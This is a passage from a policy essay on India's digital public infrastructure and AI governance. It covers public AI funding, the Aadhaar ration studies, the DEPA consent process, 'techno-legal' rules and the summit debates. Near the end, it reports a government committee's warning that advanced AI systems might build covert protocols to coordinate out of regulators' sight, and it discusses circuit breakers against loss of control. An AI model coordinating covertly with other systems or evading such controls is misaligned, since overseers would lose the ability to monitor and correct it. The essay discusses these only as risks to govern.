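On the day the summit opened, the US-based researchers Kapur and Narayanan (2026) advised visiting delegates to learn from DPI without treating it as a blueprint. In *On Building and Funding Public AI, Governments Must Be Tactical*, they start from a tension in the DPI model between its reliance on the state and its reliance on markets. AI makes this tension worse because it needs a lot of capital when governments are short of it. Public money could build shared capacity or crowd out private investment.

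Kapur and Narayanan think public funding of national models is a weak and increasingly unnecessary idea. They argue that frontier models are extremely expensive to build, and that open models trail them by months and are good enough for most public-interest applications. They therefore think governments should adapt open models to local conditions. Kapur and Narayanan still consider infrastructure the most effective kind of investment, especially when it is light and frugal, but they also want governments to step outside the digital public infrastructure framework and pay directly for work that private companies will not do.

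The monsoon forecasts fit this advice almost exactly. The government adapted existing models, used a messaging system it already owned, and paid for a service that few smallholders would have bought. The case for a national model is stronger where open models handle Indian languages badly, though even there, collecting recordings and retraining an existing model may be cheaper. Ghosh's argument still supports some spending as insurance. India could reasonably pay to keep a team that knows how to train models, without trying to match each new American or Chinese release.

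The cost of running AI also varies with the task more than the cost of processing a payment does. In a 2022 discussion paper, the Reserve Bank of India estimated that the banks, app firms and NPCI together spend about ₹2 to process a typical UPI payment of ₹800 to a merchant. That cost barely depends on who is paying or why. If a GPU rented at $1 an hour can produce one short AI answer every second, each answer costs about three hundredths of a cent in computing, much less than processing the payment. An agent that spends an hour on someone's tax problem could easily cost thousands of times as much as a short answer. A government can promise everyone free short answers, but it would have to ration longer jobs or charge for them.

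If all 38,000 GPUs ran all year at the subsidised price of $1 an hour, users would pay about $333 million, more than thirteen times the $25 million fund that India set up to help other countries with DPI. The full cost is higher because the government pays part of it. Chips also wear out or become outdated within a few years, and a model can look dated within a year, whereas UPI's basic message format has lasted for a decade.

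Sending one answer to many people avoids most of this expense. The monsoon system computed one forecast for each area and sent it to everyone there. A comparable phone advice service in Odisha, which does not depend on AI, sends farmers weekly recorded messages and has a hotline. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* puts its cost at $0.70 per farmer a year in 2021, when it reached 1.4 million people, and at $0.15 now that it reaches almost 7 million. At that price, a service for all 110 million land-owning farmers would cost under $17 million a year.

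### When the system turns people away

A public service can reach most people and still miss those who need it most. The best evidence comes from Aadhaar rather than AI. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a subsidised food programme with about 15 million beneficiaries in Jharkhand, one of India's poorest states. The state wanted ration shops to check each customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar before handing over grain, partly to stop shopkeepers from stealing it. It agreed to introduce the checks in random order across 132 sub-districts, so the researchers could compare households in places with the checks and places still waiting for them.

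The fingerprint checks alone did not reduce theft. They slightly raised the average household's cost of collecting rations, by about ₹7 a month in travel and lost time. The roughly 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand were harmed more, as the value of the food they received fell by 10%.

Later the state began using the shops' digital records to decide how much grain to send them, and it sent less to shops that should still have had stock according to those records. Theft fell sharply, but so did the amount of food households received, because some shopkeepers passed the shortage on to their customers. This second change was not randomised, so the evidence for its effects is weaker, though the timing fits.

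Defenders of biometric identity can reply that Jharkhand designed its system badly, and they can cite a good experiment. *Building State Capacity* (2016), an earlier study by the same three economists, tested biometric smartcards in Andhra Pradesh across 157 sub-districts with 19 million people. The cards made wages from a public jobs scheme arrive faster and reduced theft, without reducing access to the scheme. One important difference was that officials in Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no card, while Jharkhand made a biometric check a condition of getting food and concentrated on stopping fraud.

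An alternative route can prevent much of the exclusion if it works for the people the main system rejects. An offline mode helps when a shop has no signal, but it doesn't help a widow whose Aadhaar number was never linked to her card. She needs a shopkeeper who is allowed to serve her anyway and an official who will correct the record later. These safeguards cost money and make a little fraud possible again, so governments are tempted to remove them.

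Most of the farm services carry less risk, because a farmer who ignores a text message loses only the advice. But they can still exclude people less visibly, through language. The monsoon texts went out in five languages, and Bharat-VISTAAR started with Hindi and English, which is little help to a farmer who speaks only Tamil. Bhashini should narrow that gap as more services connect to it. Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme told the summit panel that governments need to plan for inclusion from the start, and that those that care only about efficiency will rush ahead and leave people out.

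The danger grows when AI is used to decide who gets a benefit, or when a ministry closes its local office because the chatbot seems adequate. People then have to use a service that was once optional, and a misheard answer can leave a family without rations, as a failed fingerprint check did in Jharkhand.

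## Rules written into software as a way to govern AI

On every payment, UPI's software hides the customer's PIN from the payment app, so no one has to check that the app's owner obeys the rule against seeing it. Massally and colleagues wanted governments to enforce many more rules this way. In their May 2023 essay, they tentatively called this a "techno-legal" approach, meaning one that enforces legal duties through software design as well as law.

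They based it on four governance principles. Privacy by design means that a system protects personal data by default at every stage. User autonomy lets people decide when, how and with whom they share their data. Under protocol-based supervision, a regulator changes what firms do by changing the protocol they all must use, which the authors consider more direct than issuing a regulation. Obligations in code are duties that the system carries out automatically, which leaves firms with less compliance work.

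Supervision through protocols gives a regulator a lot of power, and a change to a message format attracts less attention than a bill in parliament. Massally and colleagues don't explain how a firm or a user could challenge such a change. The technical means to enforce a rule may also go unused, as with NPCI's unenforced cap on the largest UPI apps.

### One request for bank records

DEPA puts all four principles into practice. Suppose Meena, who runs a tailoring shop, applies for a loan, and the lender wants to see six months of her bank transactions. A licensed intermediary called an account aggregator operates between the lender and her bank.

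1. The lender sends the aggregator a request stating which records it wants, why, how often it will collect them and how long it will keep them.
2. The aggregator shows Meena the request in its app. She chooses an account to share and approves the request, or refuses it.
3. If she approves, the aggregator writes the terms into a consent record and signs it digitally, so that any later change would be detectable.
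4. The lender asks for the transactions under that consent and supplies an encryption key.
5. Meena's bank checks the signature, confirms that the consent is still valid and compares the request with its terms.
6. The bank encrypts the transactions so that only the lender can read them, and sends them through the aggregator.
7. The lender decrypts them and decides whether to lend.

The software enforces the terms of consent in the middle of this process. The bank's system releases nothing without a valid consent record, and it would reject a request for two years of transactions because Meena agreed to only six months. If she withdraws her consent, later requests fail too.

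Once the lender has decrypted the transactions, Meena depends on people to enforce the rules. The consent record sets how long the lender may keep its copy, but the bank's software cannot delete that copy. The lender could also use the data to sell her insurance, or pass it to another company. Meena would then need the Reserve Bank or a court to examine the lender's systems, although the signed record would be good evidence of what she had agreed to.

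Her approval may not be much of a choice either, if every lender rejects applicants who refuse to share their records. The Reserve Bank could limit what lenders may ask for, and aggregators could then automatically reject any request that went further, but somebody would first have to decide what a fair limit is.

### India's changing position on an AI law

In December 2025, Chaudhuri described the Indian government's view of AI regulation in remarks carried by The Tribune's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025). He called regulation "obviously important" but said the government was pro-innovation. He did not think it wanted to regulate AI while the technology was still developing quickly, though he expected some regulation, as he would from any government. He was mostly reporting the government's position, but he seemed comfortable with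 it. He contrasted American and Chinese discussions of superintelligence with India's focus on farmers, patients and students.

The description was accurate at the time. A month earlier, a committee appointed by the information technology ministry had published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". The committee thought existing laws already covered many harms, such as using a deepfake to impersonate someone. It wanted each sector's regulators to govern the uses of AI, and companies to make voluntary commitments. It also found some gaps in the law. For example, India bans tests to determine the sex of a foetus, and the committee wanted that ban reviewed because AI that reads medical scans could help people get around it.

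The committee also endorsed the techno-legal approach and cited Aadhaar and UPI as models. It suggested using the approach to authenticate content, protect privacy during AI development and make automated decisions more transparent. In January 2026 the government's Principal Scientific Adviser published a white paper on the same idea. According to a summary by the Independent Directors Databank (2026), the paper argues that traditional "command-and-control" laws are not enough for systems that adapt and cross borders.

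The government has since moved towards legislation. In February it introduced binding rules on AI-generated content, which took effect ten days after the ministry announced them, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). In June the information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, signalled that India might need a new AI law. On 9 July the ministry's top official said drafting would begin, as IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) reported. By late October Vaishnaw was saying that AI's risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

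Vaishnaw had promised a consultation paper by early November, but it has not appeared. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. Rapid progress makes a law more urgent but also harder to write.

Chaudhuri had allowed for some regulation, so these events do not quite prove him wrong, but the government now plans to regulate during the period of fast development when he expected it to hold back. It also still sees a role for software. When Vaishnaw announced the paper, he said legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal solution", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

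### What software can check in an AI system

Massally and colleagues did not apply their principles to AI, and the government's committee did so only briefly. DEPA's software can stop a bad request because someone has written down in advance exactly what a good one looks like. This suggests a rough test for how far the principles carry over, which is that an AI duty is a good candidate for enforcement in code if someone can write down in advance exactly what complying with it looks like.

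Limits on data use can often be written into software. The committee's example is DEPA for AI Training, which adapts the consent system to building models. A developer trains a model on sensitive records inside a sealed computing environment and takes away the trained model without seeing the records. The committee acknowledges that the privacy technology can make models perform worse on some tests, and that the system has only a "limited role" in governing what a model does after training.

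Access controls and logs should work well for AI agents that use public systems. If a farmer's agent has permission to read a land record but not to change it, the registry's software can refuse and log every attempt to change it. This works whether the agent misunderstood the farmer, followed a fraudster's instructions or acted for reasons nobody can explain. The log could also help in a later dispute. In January, Vaishnaw said he wanted technical tools to provide safeguards that courts would accept (Patel, 2026, *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says*).

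Provenance labels, which record that an AI system made or altered a piece of content, are less reliable. A company can attach a signed label to every image its model produces, and a social media platform can check the signature. But a screenshot may lose the label, and someone running an open-weight model can switch labelling off, so a missing label doesn't show that a picture is real. The committee recognised that malicious users can bypass such tools, and that tracing content to its source can threaten people's privacy.

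Harmful advice is much harder to define in advance. Software can stop an AI farm adviser from recommending a banned pesticide because officials can supply a list of banned products, but they cannot list every answer that would be wrong for a particular field in a particular week. A second AI model could review the answers and may catch many mistakes. This is a useful safeguard, but the second model can also be wrong, so its review offers much less certainty than a bank checking a signature.

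Software can measure bias only after people choose what counts as fair. Suppose two groups of applicants repay loans at different rates. If a lender's credit scores predict the same chance of repayment in both groups, the lender will usually turn away a larger share of the reliable borrowers in the group with the lower rate. The lender could equalise the rates of these mistaken refusals, but then the same score would no longer predict the same chance of repayment in both groups. Software can calculate either measure every day, but a legislature, regulator or court has to decide which one the lender must meet.

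Rules written into software can prevent only some of an AI agent's unintended actions. A spending limit works because the payment system can reject the transaction. It would not stop the agent from sending an insulting email, or from combining permitted actions in a harmful way that its designers never considered.

The state's own use of AI raises the question of who enforces the rules against the people who write them. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argued that an Indian AI law should build on the country's DPI, borrow the EU's idea of stricter duties for riskier uses, and hold the state to the same standard as business. The last condition matters for techno-legal rules because a ministry could control both a welfare system and the code that checks it. A family wrongly refused benefits would then need someone outside the ministry to hear its complaint.

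### Diffusion and its critics

The techno-legal approach is part of a wider argument over what AI governance should be for. In April 2026, after Chaudhuri had left, Carnegie India made the case for diffusion in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays on the New Delhi summit. In the introduction, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) argue that getting AI to people and producing development gains are "legitimate organizing principles" for international cooperation. They do not think these aims should have to wait until governments have settled questions of safety.

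The best argument for this view is that delay also harms people. A country with too few doctors or farm advisers is worse off each year it goes without a useful service, and rules written around the newest models may do nothing to help it. The diffusion agenda also gained the support of more governments. Singh and colleagues point out that the United States and Britain backed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the previous summit's statement in Paris.

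That agreement also moved away from the subject of safety. By the collection's count, the word "safety" appeared 15 times in the first summit's declaration, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and six times in the Paris statement. The New Delhi declaration did not use it and referred to "secure and trusted AI" instead. The collection discloses that Carnegie India advised one of the summit's working groups, so it was partly involved in the event it was judging.

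*The India AI Impact Summit 2026* is an essay published a month before the summit by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. In it, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) question India's claim to lead the Global South. They argue that the phrase "Global South" hides conflicts of interest between countries and within them. They say governments that talk about development are often offering their populations to foreign AI companies as customers and sources of data. They see DPI as a warning because its promoters treated open technical interfaces as proof of public benefit while welfare systems shut people out. They also say that India's approach to AI alternates between leaving governance to code and leaving it to voluntary promises.

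In its column *AI Impact Summit* (2026), Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group that attended the summit, asks who will actually benefit from the promise in its motto, "Welfare for all, happiness of all". The group objects that the summit produced only voluntary commitments and no mention of human rights, though it credits the declaration with recognising the United Nations' work on AI and the participation of groups outside government. Its strongest point is that if an AI service spreads quickly and harms someone, a promise of inclusion doesn't establish who is responsible or how that person can get compensation.

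The critics are right about remedies. In the loan example, Meena needs a regulator as soon as the lender has her data. AI Now's charge that India treats governance as "no longer really the government's problem" is less convincing now, given the binding rules on AI-generated content and the planned law. Carnegie India is right that development is a legitimate aim, but the benefits still need evidence. Princeton University's research project *Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) and Artificial Intelligence (AI) in India* notes that nobody has rigorously tested many of the claims for DPI, or for combining it with AI.

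### Severe risks from advanced models

Both sides of this dispute focus mainly on how AI affects people now. Deshmukh and colleagues even criticise earlier summits for concentrating on a narrow set of future risks from the most advanced systems. As a result, neither side says much about what DPI could do if a model helped someone carry out a devastating cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or if its developers lost control of it.

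To address loss of control, the government's committee recommended human approval at critical points and automatic "circuit breakers" where a system acts too quickly for a person to intervene. DPI is a natural place to install circuit breakers. For example, a payment network could freeze an agent's account after an unusual burst of transfers, and an identity system could revoke the agent's credentials everywhere at once.

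The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, which would draw on local databases through a common format. This resembles the DPI approach because the records could stay with different regulators while officials searched across them for patterns. Companies could report their own failures without facing penalties. The database could not prevent a first accident, but it would help India learn from it.

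These tools work only where an AI system has to pass through them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and asks it for help with a weapon sends no message through a public protocol. The committee itself warned that advanced AI systems might create covert protocols to coordinate with each other, and a regulator watching the official protocol would miss the covert ones. A model could also become dangerous inside its developer's laboratory, before any Indian service had connected to it.

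Reducing those risks requires developers to take steps such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release and protecting them from theft. Governments and companies at Bletchley Park agreed to state-led testing of new models before deployment. In New Delhi, thirteen AI developers signed commitments to publish data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. The language testing could help with safety, because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages, but neither commitment deals directly with severe risks.

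In his essay for Carnegie India's collection, Tejas Bharadwaj suggests that the next summit, in Switzerland, should discuss an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, to audit AI models independently. Testing is expensive, and large companies and a few governments do most of it. A shared laboratory would treat safety testing as public infrastructure, and smaller countries could use its results without building their own laboratories. It would still need access to the models before release, and a government with the legal power to act on its findings.
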